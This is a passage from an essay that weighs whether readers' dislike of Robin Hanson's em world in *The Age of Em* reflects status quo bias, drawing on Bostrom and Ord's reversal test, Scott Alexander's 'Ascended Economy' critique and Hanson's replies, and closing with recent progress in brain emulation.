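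The second premise is the weakest, because Hanson's own description of farming contradicts it. He writes that farmers were sicker than foragers, had less leisure and did harder, duller work, and that farming brought more war, inequality and slavery. A forager who recoiled from farming for these reasons would have been right about how most people lived for thousands of years. The historian Ian Morris does argue, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), that foragers were more likely than farmers to die by violence. Even so, the forager's objections would have been more than attachment to a familiar life.

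The em world also resembles farming more than industry, because Hanson expects it to bring back subsistence wages, hard work and farmer values. So its closest precedent is the shift to farming, the change that people had the best reasons to dislike. Ems would escape the hunger and disease that made farming miserable. That is an important difference in how ems would live, but it has nothing to do with how earlier people judged the future.

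A defender could reply that farming eventually led to medicine, wealth and billions of people who are glad it happened. Those distant results may well justify farming, but Hanson leaves the distant results of the em era out of his evaluation, so he can't rely on them here.

Morris supports the third premise. He argues that a society's values depend largely on how it gets its energy, because societies whose values don't suit their way of life lose out to rivals. Farming states that accepted kings and hierarchy could field bigger armies than bands that refused to obey anyone. The British campaign against slavery is harder to explain this way. Religious activists drove much of it, and Britain later spent money and naval power suppressing a trade it had profited from. If those activists taught people something true about slavery, at least some changes in values are moral progress, and a modern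 reader who objects to the treatment of ems may be applying a lesson that humanity took a long time to learn.

If instead the third premise is entirely true and people's values merely reflect their circumstances, then so does a typical em's approval of its world, which is no better evidence than a modern reader's disapproval. In a talk on the book, Hanson compares ems to office workers, whose lives sound terrible when someone describes the boss, the dress code and the forms, but who mostly find a corner of that life they can accept. He says the same of subsistence farmers, and adds that those who could not accept their lives "didn't last very long". This explains why the residents of almost any lasting society, even a bad one, would call it tolerable.

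The advice to see the em world as ems do is still good, because ems would know facts about their lives that outsiders overlook. For example, an outsider may think of a spur's end as a death when the spur does not. But we can learn how ems feel about their lives without letting them decide whether those lives are good.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who is recoiling. Hanson suggests in *Choices* that people judge distant futures by today's norms. This could explain why someone who has just heard his talk recoils. It explains less about Caplan and Alexander, who read the whole book, as Hanson recommends, and objected to particular features of the world it describes.

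Even if all the premises were true, they would show only that people's recoil from a world is almost no evidence against it. Suppose people recoil from 95% of bad unfamiliar worlds and 90% of good ones. If a world initially seems equally likely to be good or bad, their recoil raises the probability that it is bad from 50% to about 51%. Discounting the recoil provides no evidence in the world's favour, so Hanson still needs the separate arguments that ems would be content and that their contentment would make the world better.

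### Caplan's replies

Caplan rejects the historical claim behind the charge. On Econlib, he says he reads a lot of old fiction and finds that human nature has hardly changed. He finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those in modern novels, and ancient Roman historians make more sense to him than modern ones. If he is right, people have less reason to expect their descendants to be strange, or to distrust their own reactions to a future society.

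Caplan's evidence covers only part of the period that matters. Shakespeare and the Roman historians all lived in farming societies, and foragers left no literature to compare with theirs. His examples also show that emotions and motives have stayed much the same, while Hanson's argument is about what people approve of. A reader can understand a Roman's ambition and grief and still be appalled by how calmly he accepted slavery.

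If human nature is constant, that may even help Hanson's case. Ems would have human brains, so if human nature survived the move from Rome to the modern office, it could also survive the move to a virtual one. But a constant human nature would also make readers' reactions harder to dismiss. If most people in every era have disliked exhausting work for little pay, a modern reader's dislike of it is not just a product of the industrial age.

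Caplan's other reply has a similar effect. He says no parent would be comforted to hear that most people in history lived at subsistence. Hanson is right that subsistence has been common, but common things can still be bad. For example, most parents in history lost children, and nobody thinks modern parents are biased for wanting theirs to live.

In a summary on Econlib (2016), Caplan also offers a simpler explanation for the recoil. He extends his complaint about the word "marginalized" and blames Hanson's "lurid language" for frightening readers. That could explain some of their fear for humans, but not their unease about ems, since "subsistence wage" fairly describes what ems would earn.

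### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for whether people who prefer the present have a good reason or only a bias. They start from experiments in which people favour an option because they already have it. In one, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let everyone swap. Since the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have had the one they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had.

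In another study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to reliable power and the other to cheaper power with frequent outages. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose the service they already had, and fewer than 6% of either group chose the other group's service.

Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which need not be irrational. They are concerned with a mistake in moral judgement, where someone wrongly thinks one outcome is better than another because it is the status quo.

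The reversal test works on anything that can go up or down, such as average intelligence. It has three steps:

1. Find someone who thinks that an increase would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether a decrease would also have bad consequences.
3. If they say yes, ask them to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.

A level that is better than its neighbours on both sides is a local optimum. Most quantities have few of these, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one. People who oppose change in both directions therefore owe an explanation, and if they have none, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. The test doesn't prove the change is good.

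Their double reversal test addresses the objection that change itself is harmful. Suppose average intelligence is 100, and a poison that nobody can remove from the water supply is about to lower it to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Nearly everyone would accept it, and intelligence would stay at 100. Years later, the poison starts to disappear by itself, and intelligence will rise to 105 unless somebody intervenes.

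Hardly anyone would poison the water again to keep intelligence at 100. If it is good to let intelligence rise to 105 in this case, and enhancing people who were never poisoned would have the same consequences, then that enhancement would also be good. The example is persuasive because preserving the status quo requires an action that looks absurd.

### Population, working hours and bodies

The first parameter to test is population. Suppose a critic thinks it would be bad for the number of people to rise from ten billion to a trillion. If the critic also thinks it would be bad for the number to fall by the same factor, to 100 million, they seem to imply that today's population is about right by coincidence.

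But these changes are enormous, and Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a local optimum. The critic only has to believe that the best population is somewhere between 100 million and a trillion. They might think it is 30 billion, and so favor a much larger population than today's. Small changes make a better test, because someone who thinks the world would be worse with either 1% more or 1% fewer people, all living equally good lives, has more to explain.

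A critic of the em world may not object to the size of its population. Someone who wants better lives rather than more of them could welcome a trillion people who lived well. The em world changes population, income and working hours together, so a person can reject the combination without thinking that the present level of any one is ideal.

Critics do even better on working hours. A full-time employee today works about 40 hours a week, while an em who works 12 of every 24 subjective hours with no days off works 84. Many people who dislike the idea of an 84-hour week would gladly cut today's week to 30 or 20 hours. They pass the test because they favour a change in the opposite direction, so Hanson needs an explanation for their view other than status quo bias.

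In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes Alexander's dislike of the em world to the forager preference for leisure over work. Even if the dislike does come from there, foragers might have been right that leisure matters. Hanson's better argument is that the people we admire today tend to be workaholics, so we evidently believe that someone who works nearly all the time can have a valuable life. This supports the claim that ems who love their work could live well, whether or not critics are biased.

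The test is hard to apply to bodies, because people already have fully biological brains and cannot move further in that direction. One could instead imagine replacing more or less of the body. A reader on Econlib pointed out that nobody finds artificial arms and legs horrifying, and asked why artificial brain cells that preserved both function and experience should be different. This is a good challenge to people who object to artificial parts as such, but it doesn't apply to Caplan, who doubts that such parts would preserve experience.

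A fairer way to test attitudes to bodies is to imagine offering to move people who have always been ems into biological bodies that age, fall ill and cannot be backed up. If they would refuse, and humans would refuse to become ems, at least some of these people may be choosing what they are used to. But both groups could be reasonable to refuse if their friends, skills and projects depended on the kind of body they already had.

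### Good reasons to resist a change

Bostrom and Ord discuss four arguments that people who oppose change in both directions could use to pass the test. One is that evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They think this argument rarely works for other traits, because conditions have changed and evolution doesn't select for happiness. It gives critics of an em world slightly more support. Human brains evolved to enjoy food, rest, play and company, and ems would have the same brains in an economy that left them less time for most of these. Hanson relies on selection for the unusual people who would enjoy that economy anyway.

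Transition costs are a second argument for keeping the status quo. The United States might be right to keep its old units even though the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that such costs occur once while the benefits last. That reply is weaker for biological humans facing the em era, who would permanently lose their jobs at the start of a period lasting only a year or two. In his talk, Hanson also warns that the transition could be rough. If large regions tried to stop ems from existing, the ems who emerged anyway might resent humans and treat them worse.

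A third possible reason to prefer the status quo is risk. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because a change can also turn out better than anyone expected. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early hominids, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen literature, music or humour. Risk justifies keeping the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. In his calculation about expropriation, Caplan identifies a specific loss and estimates its probability, which is the kind of reason the test requires.

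Of the four arguments, the person-affecting view that morality is about helping existing people best supports critics of the em world. Bostrom and Ord answer that existing people would also benefit from enhancement, since a more intelligent younger generation could cure more diseases and support them better in old age. Defenders of the em world can similarly answer that ems would make humans' investments extremely valuable. But Hanson himself warns that most people own little besides their ability to work. The case for ems also rests almost entirely on the welfare of people who don't yet exist, unlike the case for making existing people more intelligent.

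Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they believe. The em world looks like a hard case for the test because it changes many things at once, by huge factors, and at least one of those changes has no opposite.

### Whether preferring what exists is a bias at all

Other philosophers argue that people can be right to favour what already exists. None of the three works below is about ems, so the applications to ems go beyond what their authors wrote.

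In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that we have reason to cherish existing valuable things themselves, and not just the amount of value they contain. Suppose somebody destroyed a fine old painting and used the canvas for a slightly better one. The total value of art would rise, but most people would think the exchange wrong. A person who cares only about the total would treat the painting as replaceable by anything more valuable. Cohen allows that a large enough gain can justify a loss, and he doesn't extend his conservatism to injustice, which has no value to preserve.

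Cohen's view gives people a reason to protect humanity, its cultures and its places from being replaced in an em world, whether or not they are better than what would replace them. It gives much less reason to object to adding ems to a world where humans carry on. If ems replaced humans, the verdict would depend on how much extra weight existing things deserve. With the earlier totals of 80 billion for humans and 1,000 billion for ems, existing human welfare would need more than 12.5 times the weight of new welfare for the exchange to count as a loss. Cohen would probably resist reducing his view to a multiplier, but anyone who allows large gains to justify losses has to say roughly how large the gains must be.

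The best reply to Cohen is that anyone who happens to exist could give the same reason for preserving their own world. Foragers could have used it to oppose farming, and ems, once they existed, could use it to oppose whatever came next. Cohen could accept both conclusions, since each group would have something valuable to lose. But then his argument explains why present people may reasonably resist the em world without showing that it would be worse than the present one.

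Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) defends a related view and uses it to answer the charge of irrationality. If rationality only requires a person's preferences to fit together, he argues, it is hard to see why a preference for the status quo must be irrational. A student who would keep a mug if given one, and chocolate if given that, can consistently describe both choices as keeping what she was given. If rationality also requires people to respond to what is really valuable, a preference for existing valuable things may still be rational, because Cohen may be right that they deserve special concern.

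Bostrom and Ord have a good answer to the first half of this argument, because they are asking which outcome is morally better, not which one somebody likes. The student may keep her mug, but she would be wrong to conclude that the world is better whenever people have mugs. The second half is harder to answer, but it gives reason to preserve fewer things than critics of the em world might want. A particular person, language or forest can be worth keeping for its own value, but a population of ten billion or a 40-hour week is just a number, and it is hard to see what anyone would value in keeping it fixed.

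In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humanity and argues that favouring humans is not like racism or sexism. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which creatures can be ranked by importance, so people don't need to justify their concern for each other by citing a property that a neutral judge would value. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who consider the matter fairly and conclude that the world would be better without humans. In his view, people could agree that the aliens had reasoned well and still ask whose side to take.

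If Williams is right, Hanson's joke about oxygen atoms doesn't apply to people who are loyal to humanity, because they don't claim that atoms give anyone moral value, just as a parent doesn't love a child for some special feature of its atoms. Caplan can't use this defence without changing his position, because he objects that ems feel nothing, and loyalty would be a reason to side with humans even if ems felt everything humans do.

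Peter Singer replied to Williams that people also ask whose side you are on during wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to discourage doubts about their own group. This is a serious problem for Williams, who must explain why loyalty to a species is respectable when loyalty to a race is not. It is also unclear which side he would put ems on. An em would remember a human childhood, laugh at human jokes and love human beings. If being one of us means belonging to a biological species, ems are outsiders, but if it means sharing a human point of view, they are insiders, and loyalty gives no reason to reject them. Alexander defends values he admits are arbitrary in a way close to Williams's, while Hanson later accused people who fear AI descendants of partiality.

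### Experiments on attitudes to uploading

*What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018) reports four psychology studies in which a total of 952 participants judged stories about someone transferring a mind out of its original body. People who felt more sexual disgust and cared more about purity condemned uploading more strongly. People who knew a lot of science fiction approved of it more, as did those more anxious about death.

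The science fiction result fits Hanson's account, since people who have spent time imagining strange futures should find them less repellent. But people who already like such ideas may be more likely to read science fiction, so the correlation doesn't show that familiarity changes anyone's mind. The link with disgust suggests that some people condemn uploading for reasons unrelated to its effects on anyone. It doesn't show that all of them do, because a person can feel disgust and also have a sound objection.

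These studies measure disapproval, which isn't enough to reveal status quo bias. To detect the bias, researchers have to vary what counts as the status quo and see whether people's preferences change with it. Another limitation is that participants judged an individual's decision to upload. They could have approved of that and still been appalled by an economy of a trillion ems working for subsistence wages.

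Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias on a related question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010). Robert Nozick had imagined an experience machine that gives its user a lifetime of wonderful but simulated experiences. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers often conclude that people care about living in reality. De Brigard made simulation the status quo by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been simulated, and that they could now leave for their real life. When he told them nothing about what that real life was like, nearly half chose to stay.

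If people cared only about reality, almost all of them should have chosen to leave. So at least part of the usual reluctance to plug in seems to come from attachment to the life people already have. The experiment cannot show whether that attachment is a bias, because students who stayed may have been thinking of parents and friends inside the simulation, which is the sort of reason Cohen and Nebel defend.

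A similar experiment about ems would tell participants that they had always been ems and offer them a biological body. If most of them turned it down, that would be good evidence that people's reluctance to become ems comes largely from being used to bodies. The result would not address their objections to low wages and long hours.

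## Scott Alexander's defence of present human values

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objects to the wages and hours but concedes more to Hanson than most critics do. In his May 2016 review on Slate Star Codex, he agrees that our ancestors would be as horrified by our era as some of us are by the em era. He also finds it hard to argue, on utilitarian grounds, with a world where people happily work eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who would. (Hanson's own figure is about twelve.) He still refuses to welcome that world, for two separate reasons.

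### Approving of future values in advance

It infuriates Alexander when modern progressives approve in advance of whatever values the future adopts. They reason that their traditional ancestors would have hated racial equality, sexual openness and secularism, and that those ancestors were wrong. Alexander thinks people can do this only because they imagine a narrow range of futures. He recalls a science fiction story with starships, aliens and plenty for everyone, in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. He concludes that people who say they accept any future values mean values slightly more progressive than their own, and that they shout down anyone who describes the others.

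If he is right, the comparison with past eras proves too much. If our ancestors' horror at us were a reason to trust the future, it would be an equally good reason to trust the future in the story. Anyone who accepts some changes and rejects others must be using another standard, and the only standards people have are the ones they hold now.

Past changes also seem better in hindsight than they may have been, because they helped form the people who now judge them. Hanson has noticed a similar asymmetry in how people think about themselves. He says that only about half of those who imagine stepping into a Star Trek transporter think the person who steps out would be them, but almost everyone who imagines stepping out thinks they are the person who stepped in. He infers that people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. If so, people in every era will be comfortable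 with the changes that produced them and uneasy about the changes to come, whether values are getting better or worse.

Hanson asks readers only to look closely at the em world before they reject it, and he doesn't approve of the future in advance. Alexander gives him credit for describing a future likely to upset even people who say that changing values don't upset them, but is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset. Alexander's argument therefore works against a careless defender of the em world, but not against Hanson's more modest advice.

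A utilitarian could also reply that the future in the story is bad because its victims suffer, whatever its people believe, whereas a contented em is not a victim. This is a good reply unless someone has adjusted people's feelings to suit their treatment, because those feelings are then no longer independent evidence of how others treat them.

### Defending values that are arbitrary

Alexander points out that *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment. In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel, the state breeds and conditions people to enjoy the work it gives them. Most of them have few complaints, but most readers think something has gone badly wrong. Alexander reads such fiction as showing that people care about more than material security. He then asks whether people may at some point simply say of their values, "they're my provincial arbitrary values", and defend them whatever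 the consequences. He calls this a Lovecraftian argument, after the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose characters discover that the universe is indifferent to human concerns.

This either answers the charge of status quo bias or concedes it, depending on what "arbitrary" means. Alexander seems to mean that his values are an accident of time and place, and that he would hold different ones if he had grown up among farmers or ems. He can accept that without admitting a mistake, which is what Bostrom and Ord mean by "bias". People usually want to correct a mistake once they see where it came from. A manager who learns that she prefers one job candidate only because she interviewed him first will want to think again. Alexander knows where his values came from and keeps them. His values also don't commit him to keeping the present as it is, since someone who values leisure, love and curiosity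 may well think that people today have too little of all three.

This gives Alexander an answer to the charge of irrationality, but he can no longer claim that the em world is worse by a standard that an em, or Hanson, has any reason to accept. A slaveholder in 1800 could also have said that his values were provincial and arbitrary but still his own. Cohen excluded injustice from the things he wanted to conserve, but Alexander makes no such exception here. People who follow him may fight for their values, but his argument doesn't show whether those values are worth fighting for.

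His two arguments also support each other less than they seem to. The example of legal rape is powerful because hardly anybody thinks the wrongness of rape is a local custom, but a preference for a shorter working day is much more likely to be one. A reader could rightly reject the future in the story and still need a separate reason to reject long hours.

The comparison with *Brave New World* has a similar weakness. Huxley's citizens have no families, lasting love, serious art or free science, and the state stunts many of them before birth. Hanson's ems fall in love, belong to clans, take pride in difficult work and mostly descend from people who already loved working. The novel is a good reason to deny that comfort and contentment are enough, but its society resembles the em world only if ems later lose the other things that make a life good, as Alexander thinks they would.

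### From leisure to the Ascended Economy

Alexander imagines a spectrum with the present human world at one end and what he calls the Ascended Economy at the other. He takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, and warns that he may be misreading Land.

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and some parent will eventually buy a car to drive a child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change raises profits. Banks that exist only to increase their own value replace the shareholders. Eventually the customers are companies too, which put the batteries in trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. If every company did this,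 the economy could keep growing, and might even conquer other planets, without benefiting anyone. Alexander sees this as a dystopia, though he says that Land does not.

Alexander places the em world partway along this spectrum, because its workers have already lost their biological bodies and the ability to have children normally. He counts these as losses of humanity but doesn't argue that either is terrible in itself. He objects mostly to what ems would lose next.

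Leisure disappears first, and Hanson's spurs, which are short-lived copies of an em, already remove much of it. In Alexander's version, one em takes a holiday every day while a thousand spurs do the work, so 99.9% of the company's ems are working at any moment.

Employers would then start to alter minds. Hanson suggests that ems may suppress their sexual desire, since sex takes time and attention and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander says he can already do that to a patient with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. Mind tweaks would be much stronger than drugs because ems would have no body to suffer side effects and a tweak could act on a single region of the brain. Researchers could test each tweak on thousands of identical copies and restore any damaged ones from a backup. Alexander expects employers to keep all their workers on the equivalent of a far better Adderall, a stimulant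 for attention disorders. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy on the job. Alexander thinks an employer would increase such an em's dose rather than delete it.

Alexander worries most about control of the brain's reward system. "Wireheading", or direct stimulation of the reward centres, takes surgery in a human but would take only a line of code in an em. An em that controlled its own stimulation could be happy without any leisure. If its boss controlled the stimulation, Alexander thinks the em would be in a more abject condition than a slave. Employers who also used stimulants could have workers who never think, or want to think, about anything but their task.

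Hanson's reasons for expecting little slavery don't remove this danger, because an employer could pay an em, obey the law and still control what the em wants. Free ems are safer than slaves because they can leave, but an em may never want to leave if its employer sets its rewards.

Reward control would also undermine the argument that ems would be happy because employers select people who love work, since somebody's character before the scan matters much less once employers can set moods directly. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, argues that ems' happiness would then depend on which moods are most productive. He thinks the worldwide average for self-rated happiness, about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, is weak evidence about ems. Moods that helped hunter-gatherers survive may not help digital workers, and people may have evolved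 to be cheerful partly to impress each other. The em economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness makes the best workers, but ems might wish they had never been born if anxious concentration does. Bostrom says nobody knows which is true, and recommends keeping some way to intervene if things go badly.

Alexander's slide could thus end in outcomes of very different value. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure would be delighted by trillions of ems in constant bliss, and Alexander concedes that this would be a lesser version of turning everything into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He also says he isn't sure what it would mean for fully tweaked ems to be conscious, because they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. That confuses having experiences with having interesting ones, since the agony of a person in constant pain matters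 a great deal even though they do nothing interesting with their consciousness either.

In *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up on Slate Star Codex, Alexander admits that he probably went too far. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human. Humans should also remain the ultimate shareholders. Things could still go wrong by accident. A firm that makes mining robots out of steel and a firm that uses the robots to mine steel could keep each other in business forever. Small mismatches could also add up: if each of a hundred layers of companies served the next with 99% accuracy, only about 37% of the original purpose would survive, and at 95% accuracy, less than 1% would.

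Ems are customers as well as workers, which makes their economy harder to classify. On subsistence wages they would spend nearly all their pay on the hardware that runs them, so much of the economy would consist of workers producing what workers need to keep working. This somewhat resembles Alexander's closed loop of steel and robots. But subsistence farmers also work mainly to get the food they need to keep working, and few people think their lives are pointless, because they talk, love and enjoy things. As long as ems have lives like that, their economy serves somebody. Tweaks that took those things away would bring it much closer to the closed loop.

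In his 2004 essay, Bostrom describes how the same thing could happen without drugs or bosses. Emulated people save money by renting specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually their personal decisions. Those who insist on doing their own thinking are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and very capable society with nobody to benefit from it.

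### Hanson's reply

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds to the review by saying that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main forecast. He thinks Alexander shares the forager's preference for leisure over work so strongly that he can't see people focused on their work as human, conscious or morally valuable. Hanson finds this ironic, because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes frequent long essays, which can't leave him much time for leisure. Hanson thinks many copies of Alexander, more or less as he is, would be in demand in an em economy, and doubts that drugs to make him forget sex and concentrate harder would make him substantially more productive. He adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics too, so he can't believe that we would find no value in ems who work as hard.

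Hanson also thinks Alexander underestimates how useful human traits are. They evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start from scratch. Breaks make even motivated people more productive, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and attend to office politics. Love and sex help people form and keep those relationships. Hanson doesn't believe thoughtless workers would be the most productive, at least in the early em era.

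This is a strong reply to the crudest version of Alexander's forecast. A lawyer who could think only about the clause in front of her would miss the flaw in the rest of the contract, and her employer would soon lower the dose. But usefulness protects a human trait only until employers find something cheaper that does the same job. Breaks are an example. By Hanson's figures, which Alexander quotes in his review, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. A worker therefore needs one minute of rest for every ten of work, or a little over an hour in a 12-hour day. But Hanson suggests that many spurs will last only about an hour, which is roughly how long people can work before they need a break, so an employer who uses spurs can avoid paying for breaks.

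Sex and love are also at risk. In the book, Hanson says that tweaks might greatly reduce the desire for sex and intimate relationships without making ems less productive, and that many of the most productive ems might accept such changes. In his reply, he says that love and sex can help people work together. Both could be true in different jobs, but then ems would keep their capacity for love only in jobs where it makes them more productive.

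Alexander's own career is also a less comforting example than Hanson supposes, because he wrote his essays outside his job. A clinic that copied him to treat patients would have no use for a 9,000-word review of a book about ems, and might pay for a modification that kept him focused on the patients. Another employer might copy him to write, but that copy would write what sold, whereas people admire the original partly because he chooses what to think about.

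Hanson never addresses the possibility that a boss could control an em's rewards. He quotes Alexander's warning about workers who think only of their task, but he omits the paragraph on reward centres, so the warning directly follows a remark about sexual desire. In the review, the "that" in "Combine that with the stimulant use" refers to a boss's control over rewards, but in Hanson's excerpt it seems to refer to a loss of interest in sex, which is much less frightening.

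He could have given a partial answer. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner began in the 1950s, rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward areas of their own brains and neglected other things. An em that did the same would be useless to its employer, who would have to make the reward depend on good work and therefore measure that work. Measuring it is easy for an em who checks invoices and much harder for one who plans a legal strategy. This difficulty would protect some ems from the kind of control Alexander describes, but not those in routine jobs.

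Hanson doesn't address the argument about approving of future values in advance, and he hardly needs to, because he doesn't approve of them in advance. He responds to the defence of arbitrary values by tracing Alexander's preference for leisure back to foragers. But Alexander had already called his values provincial, and learning their origin gives him no new reason to abandon them.

Hanson says that he isn't offering "any long term assurances" and that it is reasonable to worry about what people will lose. The typical em would live through about 2,000 years during the era, which is plenty of time to discover profitable tweaks, so a reassurance about the early part of the era is of limited value. He sounds more worried elsewhere. *On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, discusses the prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants,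 and calls it "disturbing". In a comment on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a writer who is evidently Hanson says that we value things about our culture that would be lost if very different cultures replaced it, and Alexander could say the same about the em world.

### Other verdicts

Alexander talks of defending his values no matter what, but his final judgement is milder. He writes that if we suppress some of our horror, we can dismiss the Ascended Economy as "morally neutral", because its workers would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently wireheaded. Humans could live on their investments in enclaves like those of the Amish. He considers this outcome slightly worse than a future with a friendly superintelligence, but much better than we have any right to expect. He seems to want his values to survive somewhere, but not to need them to govern everything.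 A total utilitarian would be harder to satisfy, because an economy of unconscious workers would use up resources that could have supported an enormous number of good lives.

He later specified what he wants to preserve in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals, cared about things like art and philosophy, and didn't take over by force. If emulations are conscious, Hanson's unmodified ems could meet all these conditions. Ems who could think only about their task would fail at least the condition about art and philosophy. By these standards, how employers alter ems' minds matters much more than whether ems have biological bodies.

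Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, found the em world "quite horrific for everyone involved". This goes further than Alexander, who accepts that ems might be happy. Poole said he would regard a plan to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder. If ems had human minds, he argued, they might feel the same way, and many of the social changes Hanson predicts would never happen. Hanson replied in *Guardian on Age of Em* that only a few of the world's billions of people need to be willing, and that if very few were, each would earn trillions. This addresses Poole's doubt about the forecast, but not his horror at it. Hanson said he was fine with people disliking the em world if they understood it. He did not find it appalling himself and would be quite disappointed if seeing it up close changed his mind.

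The sociologist Steve Fuller, in a review for the Journal of Posthuman Studies, worried more about humans than ems. He thought ems might come to neglect humans, much as humans neglect other primates, and that the best humans could hope for might be something like a wildlife sanctuary. He suggested considering a "zoopolis", in which the law formally includes other species in political and economic life. Hanson answered that he imagined humans and ems sharing legal, financial and political institutions, as retirees and workers do now. But he accepted that with enough change, ems could see humans more as we see animals.

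Fuller also read Hanson as assuming that uploading would force people to rethink their values, including the value they place on *Homo sapiens*. Hanson replied that he considers changes in values but doesn't assume them, and that most of those he considers come from changes in income. His reply doesn't address the changes Alexander fears most, which employers would make deliberately.

Anders Sandberg, who has written about the feasibility of brain emulation, expects *The Age of Em* to become a classic. But in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he agrees with Alexander that an Ascended Economy could be more terrible than a world of ems on subsistence wages, and he connects it with Bostrom's 2004 essay. Like Alexander, Caplan expects ems to lack many human qualities. Writing on Econlib, Caplan thinks employers would get such workers by copying the most "robot-like people", while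 Alexander expects employers to start with someone like himself and remove whatever isn't profitable.

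## Hanson's extension of the argument to AI descendants

Both sides of the dispute over how employers would treat ems assume that employers would still want them. Hanson based *The Age of Em* on the assumption that emulation would arrive before any other kind of AI could replace human workers wholesale. As of late 2026, AI systems trained on text and other data, without brain scans, do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. Since writing the book, Hanson has applied much of his defence of ems to these other AIs.

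### Why Hanson expected ems first

Hanson expected ems first mostly because he expected ordinary AI to be slow. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that at past rates of progress, a typical subfield of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, it doubles twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months.

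After the book came out, he argued in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that ems would find work even in competition with advanced AI. Asphalt carries nearly all road traffic because it beats gravel almost everywhere, but people still walk despite owning cars, because journeys differ so much. Mental work is also very varied. What threatens human workers is that computer hardware keeps improving and brains don't. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they would take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost. Hanson raised his unconditional estimate that the book would be a useful guide to 80%. (He quotes the book's figure as 5%, Alexander as 10%.)

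This argument assumes that no single team suddenly invents a general AI that outdoes everyone else's, a scenario Hanson called "pretty crazy". So far none has, and several companies compete with similar systems. But those systems are a more uniform technology than he had in mind. The same model can draft a contract, write a program and explain a medical test, so by his own reasoning AI has come to look more like asphalt. As late as 2023 he thought AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans on most job tasks, a forecast that now looks much too slow for work done at a computer.

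If other AI is cheaper, ems may not earn even a subsistence wage. Suppose an em's hardware costs 100 a year and an AI does the same job for 10. No employer will pay the em more than 10, so it cannot cover its costs. Some ems might live on savings or gifts, but trillions of working ems would need jobs where they offered better value than AI.

Hanson thinks his scenario would stay "pretty relevant" even if ems earned only 10% of world income. If their numbers shrank in proportion, from a trillion to 100 billion, and each had a welfare of 1, adding their welfare to humanity's 80 billion would still more than double the total. But other AIs would then do much of the remaining work, and whether they had any welfare could matter more than how the ems fared.

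### How far brain emulation has got

Hanson was wrong about the order in which ems and other AI would arrive because other AI came sooner than he expected, not because emulation research fell behind his schedule. He guessed that ems would arrive within about a century, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

The largest brain map so far is of a fruit fly. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain call modelling it "out of reach".

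According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly in March 2026 whose movements came from a model of 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, with a reported behavioural accuracy of 91%. It cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. An em with the same defect might keep the skills it had at the time of the scan, but it could not learn a new client's name.

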